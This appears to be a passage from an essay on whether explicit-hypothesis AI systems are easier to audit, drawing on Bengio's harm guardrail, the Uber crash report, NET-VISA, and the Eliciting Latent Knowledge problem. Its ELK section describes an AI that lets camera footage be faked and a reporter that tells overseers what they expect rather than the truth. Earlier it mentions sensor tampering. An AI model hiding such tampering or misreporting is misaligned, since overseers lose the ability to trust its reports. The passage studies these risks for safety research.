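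The rule also helps when data can't distinguish between two hypotheses. One hypothesis might define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the harm sensor records. The two make identical predictions as long as the sensor works. With a small enough cutoff, the set will very probably contain both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

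The rule's drawback is that it forbids many actions. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about the rewards. The formula above would require a cutoff below about 0.00005 for a guarantee with a 5 per cent chance of failure. When the cutoff was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. The guardrail rejected few actions at cutoffs close to 1, and explosions were frequent.

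At intermediate cutoffs, the worst-case rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The averaging guardrail also avoided all explosions when the researchers set a low enough limit on risk. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think the worst-case rule works better in practice, though only that rule comes with the guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. Cohen and colleagues also designed learners that ask for help when their leading hypotheses conflict. In the tile game, the risk of the run is 0.01 under the switch hypothesis and 0.40 under the no-effect hypothesis, so such an agent would stop and ask. An overseer who knows how the door works could resolve this with one answer,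 whereas a guardrail that only blocks actions would leave the agent stuck.

A list of particles can also omit hypotheses. A rule with a posterior of 0.04 has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from ten randomly drawn particles, and the worst case can't account for a missing hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the right set of hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior.

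### What the Uber car took the pedestrian to be

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, uses the car's recorded data to show how its software had classified her at each moment and where it expected her to go.

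| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
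| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system recorded no sensor failures and tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the investigators could trace the fault to how the software interpreted what it detected. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so each change lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

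The car was not an explicit-hypothesis system, because it held one label at a time and gave no weight to the alternatives. With a weighted list, it could have kept a single history of her positions and used it as evidence for or against every label. This would have helped only if the list had included a pedestrian crossing mid-block and the car had acted on that possibility.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That was the company's own assessment, but it illustrates how a readable record let engineers find the faulty step, replace it and ask what the car would have done.

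The crash also shows why designers resist caution. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. A car that planned for the worst plausible label would raise more false alarms and put more pressure on its designers to add such delays.

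None of these records helped the operator who was supposed to be overseeing the car. A tablet showed her the car's movement and its route, which Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

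### Event lists that analysts check every day

People have checked the output of a Bayesian system on a much larger scale in the search for secret nuclear tests. The CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs a worldwide network of stations that record vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air. Software tries to identify which of the stations' detections came from the same earthquake or explosion and which are noise, and human analysts review its list of events. According to Ali and Alamneh, the automatic lists contain false associations and miss real events, so the analysts also search the recorded signals for missed events. Analysts confirmed about a million events between 2000 and 2024.

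NET-VISA, a newer program for this job, contains a probabilistic model of where events tend to happen, how waves travel and how likely each station is to detect them. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, 2025) describes it as a physics-based model with a search procedure that looks for the most likely set of events behind the detections. The analysts therefore receive one best explanation of the data, not a list of complete rival explanations. But each event has a score that compares the hypothesis that it happened with the hypothesis that its detections have other causes.

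An overseer can use these scores to check how much the prior counted against an event. NET-VISA's prior favors places that have had many earthquakes, so the program could in principle reject a bomb test in a place that has had few. For North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, the unlikely location lowered the score by only about 13 on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence from the stations was strong enough that the total was still about 820.

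Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA to find events that the older program, Global Association, left out. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, compared three periods of 1,200 days, two before the change and one after. Analysts confirmed 4.6 per cent more events after the change, or about seven more a day. The number of events they added by scanning for ones missing from the main list rose by 17.9 per cent. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but more earthquakes don't explain the rise, because the older program's list shrank slightly in the third period, which Ali and colleagues attribute to fewer earthquakes.

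Designers also had to decide how to weigh missed events against false ones. The measure Shashkin describes counts a missed event about ten times as much as a false one, because analysts can delete a false event but may never see a missed one. In 2025 the CTBTO's working group on verification approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts' review (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

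The gains show that a Bayesian model can find real events that an older program missed. They provide little evidence about whether readable beliefs make checking easier, because the analysts judge an event mainly by going back to the recorded signals, and they could check a neural network's list of events in the same way.

### Do people who can see a model's workings catch its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to testing that in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in all. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, which came from a formula that added a dollar amount for each feature. Only some participants could see the formula. In the first three experiments, the formula used two features for some participants and eight for others.

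The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The researchers deliberately chose this apartment as a test and measured how far people's own estimates moved away from the prediction.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
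|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they saw it |

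Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the short formula guessed well, which may have pulled their own price toward the inflated figure. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since the harm disappeared when people formed their own view first or when a message drew their attention to the apartment.

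Both remedies would be easy to apply to a belief record. The overseer could write down what they think is happening before opening the record, and the software could flag situations unlike those the system has encountered before. The remedies removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, but neither made the people who saw it better than the others at catching the mistake.

The amount of detail also matters. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including people who saw no formula. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually regard as interpretable. Participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, or how the output would change if the input changed slightly.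 Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic steps rose. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is 4,000 lines long, which is far more to follow than a formula with eight features.

Reading a belief record also requires understanding probabilities, which reading the apartment formula did not. With the tile agent, a reader who overlooks the prior, as in Rescorla's blood-test example, may mistake a likelihood for a posterior. This would do no harm for "switch", where the likelihood is 0.6 and the posterior is 0.62. But for "no effect" they are 0.3 and 0.21, so the reader would overestimate how probable the agent thinks that hypothesis is.

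In 2019, Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues wrote in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages* that the field had paid very little attention to basic questions of psychology, including how users picture Bayesian probability. They warned that people without a deep understanding of approximation would find it especially hard to judge its effect on their results. Experts have trouble too when inference goes wrong. In principle a probabilistic program describes only the model and a separate algorithm does the inference, but an expert has to know how that algorithm works to find the fault. An overseer may therefore understand every line of a hypothesis and still be unable to explain why it has a strange weight.

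None of these experiments compares an audit of an explicit-hypothesis system with an audit of an end-to-end network that does the same job. A fair comparison would plant the same false belief in both systems, give two groups of auditors equal time and the best tools for their system, and count how many auditors find the error. It would also have to count false alarms, since an auditor who flags everything will find every planted error.

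The participants in the apartment experiments also had a different task from an auditor's. They were members of the public who used a model to price a series of apartments, and nobody asked them to look for faults in it. The researchers did the auditing when they read the formula, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed apartments that would expose the fault. They write that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see.

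## Do readable labels tell an auditor what a hypothesis means?

The researchers in the apartment experiments could tell that their formula overvalued bathrooms because the input named "bathrooms" was the number of bathrooms. If it had been the number of rooms with a water pipe, they could have followed all the arithmetic and still misjudged the formula. An auditor who reads that the tile agent gives "switch" a weight of 0.62 likewise relies on "switch" being an accurate label.

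*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that people trust readable labels far too much, and that explicit models look easier to interpret than neural networks only because of these labels. It is a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Several researchers replied in defence of explicit models, and the best replies refute part of Wentworth's claim but not a narrower version of it.

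### The argument from random strings

Wentworth's example is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow is a direct influence. The season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. To find the probability of one complete situation, a computer multiplies one entry from each table:

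P(season) × P(rain given season) × P(sprinkler given season) × P(wet given rain and sprinkler) × P(slippery given wet)

The multiplication doesn't use the words, so the computer would get the same result if the nodes had random strings for names. The mathematics also doesn't make the model about rain, because the same diagram could describe sleep. The season would influence room temperature and exercise, both of these would influence how well someone sleeps, and sleep would influence the next day's work.

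Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its insides to things outside it. For a neural network, finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees would count as a success. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to work out which node represents rain once the names are removed, and he thinks people are no better at this than at finding the tree neuron. If he is right, explicit models leave the main problem unsolved. The labels may even do harm, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" assumes they know what the node means, a mistake they wouldn't make with an unnamed neuron.

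The tile agent could mislead an auditor in this way. Suppose a programmer accidentally swaps the names "key" and "switch". The record now gives "key" a weight of 0.62, but the agent still stands on the tile and runs for the far door. A careful auditor could catch the mistake, because the hypothesis named "key" assigns a 0.6 probability to a door opening when the agent steps on the tile, which is how a switch behaves. But the auditor needs the labels "door" and "steps on" to see this. If those were random strings too, the auditor couldn't tell from the record what its three rows of numbers meant.

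Designers usually fix the meanings of some terms where data enter a system and actions leave it. If a node takes its value from a rain gauge, an auditor can cover the gauge and watch the node change, whatever the node is called. Other terms get their meaning from mathematics. If someone renamed AutoGP's periodic kernel "k7", its formula would still describe a repeating pattern. Wentworth's argument is strongest for *latent variables*, which a system infers and no instrument measures. A system that models more than a simple game or a single series of numbers is likely to need a great many of them.

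### What an auditor gets from structure alone

Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, defended explicit models in replies to Wentworth that appear in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*. Xuan concedes that programs learned from data often have uninformative variable names, but distinguishes *naming interpretability* from *structural interpretability*, which a system has when its designers chose a space of hypotheses whose structure makes sense to people. One of Xuan's examples is the handwriting programs of Lake and colleagues, where a reader can see that a program describes a sequence of pen strokes even if its variable names are meaningless. Another is the kind of time-series formulas that AutoGP searches.

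Another commenter on the post imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a huge Bayesian network. The researchers would regard this as a great advance, even if they couldn't name a single node. The designers of an explicit system know from the start what kind of computation it performs. They also know what it can't do, because its inference algorithm only combines the influences in the diagram, while a neural network can perform almost any computation its connections allow. Wentworth partly agreed, but noted that Bayesian networks and neural networks are both circuits that restrict which parts can influence each other directly.

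Without readable labels, the structure of a system's hypotheses gives an auditor only part of what an audit needs. An auditor might learn that hypothesis 4,417 has a weight of 0.62, that its weight was 0.3 before observation 83, and that three other hypotheses compete with it. The auditor would then know how strongly the system holds the belief and on what evidence, but not what the belief is about, and so couldn't check whether it was true.

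### How many parts have no name?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks Wentworth's point is important but his title is too strong. A later review of the post supports this view by comparing the number of unlabelled parameters that a neural network and a probabilistic program need for the same task. If the program needs 5 and the network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer, but nobody can interpret either. The review suggests that a fairer title would have said that explicit systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

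There is reason to expect M to be smaller than N, because a system that does a lot of inference and planning while it runs can work out many answers from a compact model, whereas a network has to store more of them in its connections. But this helps an overseer only if the model is small enough to read. Byrnes has compared an image classifier with 100 million connection weights to an imaginary one written in five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He considers the Python less inscrutable, but not by much.

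Xuan answers that people already use enormous symbolic models that no individual fully understands. Examples are Unity, a game engine that simulates the physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's software for turning a described scene into an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics across the globe. All of them are useful, and in Xuan's view far more interpretable than learned neural models. They count against the maxim, proposed by the writer Gwern in the discussion, that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful.

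These examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, people wrote them piece by piece, and whoever wrote a piece usually knew what it was for and named it accordingly. Xuan acknowledged that the hard part is getting a machine to build models as people do, and described automatic programming as in its infancy. Language models have since become far better programmers, as WorldCoder and PoE-World illustrate. Wentworth extended his argument to software that people write. Variables in large programs come to mean something other than what their names suggest, and he thinks one can view many ordinary bugs as cases of this.

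Byrnes agrees that large models can be useful and readable, but doubts that a readable one could be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He imagines a program-writing system whose model of the whole world would have to cover the usual colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than one of handwritten characters. Xuan had suggested that software could supply missing names, since researchers were already using language models to restore meaningful names to deliberately obscured code. Byrnes asks how software would name the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten has when he thinks about mathematics, or that Martin Luther King had when he wrote a speech.

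Xuan and Byrnes agree that end-to-end networks would be harder to read than learned programs. Xuan concludes that researchers should pursue the programs, but Byrnes concludes that both routes lead to serious trouble and that researchers urgently need a way to interpret either kind of model. Byrnes's numbers are guesses about systems nobody has built. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is readable line by line, but the game has few kinds of object, and separate software had already named them.

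### A diamond in a vault

Accurate labels on every node might not be enough either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why with the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the machinery. Its *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

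Some of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a copy or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. The predictor must in some sense have represented the tampering to predict what the camera would show afterward. Christiano and colleagues want a way to extract that knowledge.

The obvious method is to train a second output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for simple episodes they understand. From these, the reporter might learn to translate what the predictor represents into plain language, but it might equally learn to predict what a person watching the video would answer. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also produced the report, calls the first a *direct translator*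 and the second a *human simulator*. Both answer yes when the diamond is safe, but if a thief takes it and makes the camera show it still in place, only the direct translator answers no.

The two give identical answers in the simple episodes, so training can't separate them. One proposed remedy rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes between more situations. The Alignment Research Center found that this can fail too, because a reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers at random.

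*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general version of the problem. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't check its answers about sunshine. An AI that reports its best guess and one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct can both do perfectly in training. According to the theorem, no training method that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

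The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who reads the predictor directly instead of asking it questions. The difficulty remains in that case, although explicit hypotheses seem suited to direct reading. Christiano and colleagues find it even when they assume a predictor that reasons with an explicit Bayesian network. They assume that people also think with a Bayesian network, but one with different nodes. The AI's nodes might be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. They accept that a real predictor would be messier, but chose the simple case because a good method ought to work there. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later call for solutions, every known counterexample depends on a mismatch between the two networks.

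Suppose the predictor's network has no node for the diamond. It has 40,000 nodes for how patches of surface in the vault reflect light, how hard things press on the floor, and how much current flows in each wire. Each node has an accurate label, such as "reflectance of patch 20,316", and a posterior that anyone can look up. "The diamond is on the pedestal" corresponds to a pattern across hundreds of these nodes, and "a glass copy is on the pedestal" to a slightly different one. An auditor could read the entire record without finding out whether the diamond was there.

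A system's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world, so this is a problem of *ontology mismatch*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The mismatch can remain even when the human and the AI have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a drone that sends its operator all its sensor data, including distances measured by laser. The operator can't make sense of the cloud of laser points, but the drone may be able to infer the shape of every object in it.

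Xuan would avoid the mismatch by building systems that learn world models people can understand, check and edit, which would leave less hidden knowledge to elicit. Xuan describes this as a minority view among alignment researchers. The approach requires limiting the system to human concepts, or at least to concepts it can build from them. If the best predictions need other concepts, the designers have to choose between a more readable model and a more accurate one.

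### Would a good world model use our concepts?

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis expects advanced AI systems to develop world models with recognizable concepts in a consistent format, even if nobody designs them that way. An overseer who could read such a model would see what the AI knew, and could add or remove concepts. Ruthenis thinks this would be enough to make an AI safe even if its goals and plans stayed hidden, because people could use the concepts they found to specify what they wanted.

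Wentworth's case rests partly on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which he has done much to develop. It holds that the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it more useful than others, so different minds that model the world efficiently will arrive at similar concepts. For example, "tree" is a useful category for anyone who has to predict what happens in a forest. If the hypothesis is true, the SmartVault's predictor probably has a concept close to "diamond" somewhere in it.

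Ruthenis also argues that a planner must be able to look up any fact in the world model, since there is no way to know in advance which ones will matter, and that this is easier if the facts are all in one format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model instead of decoding it one feature at a time. He expects a single world model instead of many small ones for the same reason. For example, an AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them will do better at both if it can connect what it learns from each.

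The main evidence against Ruthenis comes from language models, and he reports it himself. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a model's stored location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model then placed the tower in Rome when it talked about the tower, but didn't mention it when it talked about Rome. Similarly, changing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model said about particular cheeses. If the model kept its knowledge in a single store, these changes should have carried over. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have failed to find the unified model, and partly because it forms only in more capable systems. The second explanation makes his prediction hard to test before those systems exist.

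Even a shared ontology could leave out what an overseer cares about. Ruthenis cites a theorem that an AI performing a task optimally must retain the information that affects its decisions. His example is a self-driving car, which can ignore planes overhead but should notice heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility. By the same reasoning, a predictor trained solely on video needs to represent the difference between a diamond and a glass copy only if that difference will eventually affect the video.

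If Ruthenis is right, explicit systems would lose part of their advantage. His argument concerns the world models that form inside end-to-end networks, so researchers could find the same concepts there. If he is wrong, an explicit system that invents its own latent variables could be as hard for its overseers to understand as an end-to-end network.

### How to test a label

How far an auditor can trust a label depends on where it came from. A hypothesis written in code or ordinary language uses words that already have established meanings. A language model that names a function "player touches skull" learned those words from people, and will usually write code that matches them. Bengio's proposal to anchor the meaning of hypotheses in natural language relies on this. The match can fail, as it did in the rowing stories, but an auditor can find this by reading the code. PoE-World's "skull"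 label can also be wrong if the vision software applies it to the wrong patch of pixels.

A learned latent variable has no established usage to fix its meaning. Training gives it whatever role improves the system's predictions, and someone names it afterwards, usually because it tends to be high when the named thing is present. But the variable may be tracking something else that is usually present at the same time, just as the agent that seemed to pursue coins was running to the end of the level.

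Suppose an auditor tests whether a latent variable named "sprinkler on" tracks the sprinkler by comparing it with the real sprinkler on 200 mornings. On 10 of those mornings, a gardener ran the pump but left the valve shut, so the sprinkler stayed off. The table compares a variable that tracks the pump with one that tracks the sprinkler but makes random errors 5 per cent of the time.

| Mornings | Number | Correct readings if it tracks the pump | Correct readings if it tracks the sprinkler, with errors |
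|---|---|---|---|
| Pump and sprinkler both on | 95 | 95 | About 90 |
| Pump and sprinkler both off | 95 | 95 | About 90 |
| Pump on, sprinkler off | 10 | 0 | 9 or 10 |
| All | 200 | 190 | About 190 |

Both variables are right 95 per cent of the time, so an auditor can't use overall accuracy to decide what the name should be, but can use the 10 unusual mornings. The auditor should therefore look for cases in which the named thing and the things that usually accompany it don't occur together, or create such cases by running the pump with the valve shut.

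The auditor can also change the variable and see what the system predicts. If setting it to "on" makes the system expect wet grass, the name looks right. If the system expects a higher electricity bill and dry grass, the variable probably stands for the pump. Xuan points to research by Geiger, Icard and Potts on *causal abstraction*, a systematic version of this test. Researchers write a simple model in human terms and check whether changing its parts has the same effects as changing the corresponding parts of the complicated system. If a variable passes, its label is justified for the situations tested.

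One person working without a break would need about 19,000 years to test a billion labels this way, at ten minutes each. Someone auditing a large model would have to automate the work, test only the labels that matter to a particular decision, or hope that Ruthenis is right about a common format.

They also require someone to know the truth independently. The owners of the SmartVault could swap the diamond for a glass copy themselves and see which variables changed. They could repeat this with every trick they could think of to learn which variables track the diamond in those cases. But a variable that passed might still fail under a method of theft that only the AI had worked out, which the owners could not test.

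## Are the stated probabilities the right ones?

Even if an auditor has tested the labels in a belief record and trusts them, the weights beside the labels may be wrong. The system may have miscalculated the posterior from its priors and likelihoods, or those priors and likelihoods may misdescribe the world. The tile agent has only three rules and can apply Bayes' theorem exactly, so any fault in its weights must come from its priors or likelihoods. Larger systems have to approximate, so their weights usually differ from the exact posterior.

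### Why exact weights are out of reach

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe there isn't one. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works because a Bayesian network can encode such a puzzle.

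A model could contain 50 yes-or-no quantities, each with a probability of 0.5, and a final node that is true only if their values satisfy a long list of constraints. The final node has a probability above zero only if some combination of values satisfies them all, so calculating that probability shows whether such a combination exists. If exactly one combination works, the probability is 1 in 2⁵⁰, and rejection sampling would need about a quadrillion runs, on average, to find it.

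Approximating the right probability is hard too. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that getting within a fixed margin of it, such as 0.1 either way, is also NP-hard in general. Under an assumption most complexity theorists accept, randomized methods that usually succeed can't do it quickly either. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that getting within a fixed *ratio* of the right answer is as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle, which is probably harder than finding one.

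These results describe the worst case, and a practical model may be nothing like a disguised puzzle. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022), some classes of network have much faster exact methods. Dagum and Luby (1997) explain in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the hardness of approximation also depends on probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. For networks without them, they found a fast randomized method. It requires that an outcome's highest probability under any combination of causes is not too many times its lowest. In the tile game, the door opens with a probability of 0.6 if the tile is a switch and 0.1 if it is a key, a ratio of 6. But if a key could never open the door, the ratio would be infinite. The guarantee of speed therefore doesn't cover rules with no exceptions, which are the easiest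 for people to read.

The theorems therefore rule out a general-purpose inference engine that an auditor could trust on every model without testing it, but they don't show that any particular system has the wrong weights. An end-to-end network that had to answer the same questions would face the same limit, because the questions themselves are hard.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful because neural estimators can converge on the true posterior as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. Extra computing power would then help safety. But an overseer can't tell from convergence in the limit how close today's estimate is, and in the worst cases the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the model.

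### What a short list leaves out

Sampling methods introduce errors that an auditor can estimate. After the door opens once, the true posterior probability of the key hypothesis is 0.17. If the record consists of ten independent samples from the posterior, each has a 0.83 chance of being some other hypothesis. The chance that key is missing from the record altogether is therefore 0.83¹⁰, or about 15 per cent.

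Rarer hypotheses need much longer lists. A list needs 299 samples to have less than a 5 per cent chance of missing a hypothesis with a true weight of 1 per cent. The recorded weights of the hypotheses that do appear are also rough. With ten samples, the closest possible estimate of the true weight of 0.62 on switch is 0.6, and the record shows 0.6 only about a quarter of the time.

A list may also be shorter than it looks. Suppose a record contains five particles with different hypotheses, one with a weight of 0.96 and four with weights of 0.01. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

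1 ÷ (0.96² + 4 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.922 ≈ 1.08

Five equal weights of 0.2 would give an effective sample size of exactly 5. The lopsided list carries about as much information as a single sample, although an overseer who opens it sees five hypotheses. The evidence may really favour the first hypothesis that strongly, or the system may have found only one tolerable candidate and missed better ones. The effective sample size is the same in both cases, so a low value is a reason to run the system for longer, but not yet a reason to distrust its top hypothesis.

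A high effective sample size is even weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, because the particles may leave out the most probable rule. Suppose the tile agent draws ten particles from its prior and gets seven keys, three no-effects and no switch. A draw of ten leaves out switch about 3 per cent of the time. When the door opens, each key particle gets a weight of 0.1 and each no-effect particle gets 0.3. The effective sample size is 7.5 out of 10, even though the most probable rule is missing. Resampling can also hide a problem, because it makes all the weights equal even if every particle is now a copy of the same one. An auditor should look at the weights from before resampling and count how many distinct hypotheses remain after it.

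### Settling on one explanation

Many designers avoid sampling because it is slow. With *variational inference*, they instead choose a family of simple distributions and adjust the parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. The most common version, called *mean-field*, treats every unknown quantity as independent of the others.

Suppose a room has two red tiles, and the evidence shows that they are the same type, with an even chance that both are switches or both are traps. A mean-field method has to give each tile its own probability, independent of the other's. If it gives each tile a 0.5 chance of being a switch, it implies a 0.5 chance that one is a switch and the other a trap, which the evidence excludes. The standard measure of closeness penalizes this infinitely, so the method has to declare with certainty either that both tiles are switches or that both are traps. The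 belief record then shows a probability of 100 per cent for one type, when the correct probability is 50 per cent.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved that this happens in general when two explanations are far enough apart. Any method that correctly finds the best mean-field approximation will put nearly all the weight on one of them, so better software can't help. If the two are equally good, the starting point of the calculation can determine which one gets the weight. Otherwise, even a tiny difference between them is enough to decide it. If the evidence favoured switches by 51 to 49, the best mean-field answer would be 100 per cent switches. As a remedy, Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the coordinates before treating them as independent, but they designed this for two explanations and leave the general case to future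 work.

A richer family of distributions may not fix the problem either. According to *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024), the optimization can lose an explanation even when the family can represent all of them, because two candidates converge or the weight of one shrinks to zero.

*An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) notes that a variational method also tends to understate the spread within the explanation it keeps. If two quantities have a bell-shaped posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the range a mean-field method gives for each is less than half as wide as it should be. AutoGP's particles can overstate or understate uncertainty by chance, but a mean-field method systematically understates it. An auditor who sees a weight that implies high confidence should therefore check which method produced it.

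### When every hypothesis on the list is wrong

Even exact calculation can produce false confidence if none of the hypotheses is true. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) give the example of tossing a fair coin many times to compare two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Both start with a weight of 0.5. Although they are equally wrong, after enough tosses one of them will usually have a weight close to 1.

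Suppose a system tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time or that it does so 40 per cent of the time, and gives them equal weight at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 1,000 tosses, 510 heads would put a weight of 0.9997 on 60 per cent, and 490 heads would put the same weight on 40 per cent. Both results are ordinary for a fair coin.

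| Tosses of a fair coin | Chance that both wrong hypotheses keep a weight between 1 and 99 per cent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

More data makes things worse here, because random surpluses of heads or tails grow as the tossing continues. If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, it eventually gets nearly all the weight, but that can take many tosses, and Yang and Zhu write that the method may become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They also compared hypotheses of 42 per cent and 60 per cent. The first is closer to the truth, yet after 1,000 tosses the second has a weight above 99 per cent in about 15 per cent of cases.

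Evolutionary biologists use Bayesian methods to work out family trees of species. The posterior probability for a tree is so often 100 per cent that researchers commonly report it only when it is lower. Yet different assumptions about how DNA changes can give conflicting trees from the same data, each with a probability near 100 per cent. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same problem in prominent work in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures showed little difference in fit. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case with infinitely many hypotheses in which most of the probability stays on bad ones however much data arrives, though which bad ones changes along the way.

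This is probably the most serious weakness of a belief record, because a list of hypotheses about a complicated world is unlikely to include the exact truth. But testing the winning hypothesis by itself, as with the switch rule, exposes the fault in the coin example at once. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and 510 is far outside the normal range.

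### Doubt in unfamiliar conditions

Supporters of Bayesian methods often argue that keeping several hypotheses makes a system more uncertain when conditions change. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions in every familiar case may make different predictions in a new one, and that difference should show up as uncertainty. Whether this works in practice is disputed. One of the fuller exchanges was on LessWrong, in a discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes checking AI actions against a world model.

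Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued that handling unfamiliar situations is a core advantage of Bayesian methods, perhaps as important as readability. He wrote that several patterns usually fit the training data, and a neural network tends to put far too much weight on one of them. For example, a network trained to tell types of tank apart may instead learn to tell night from day. A learner that kept track of every plausible pattern would notice when those patterns made different predictions.

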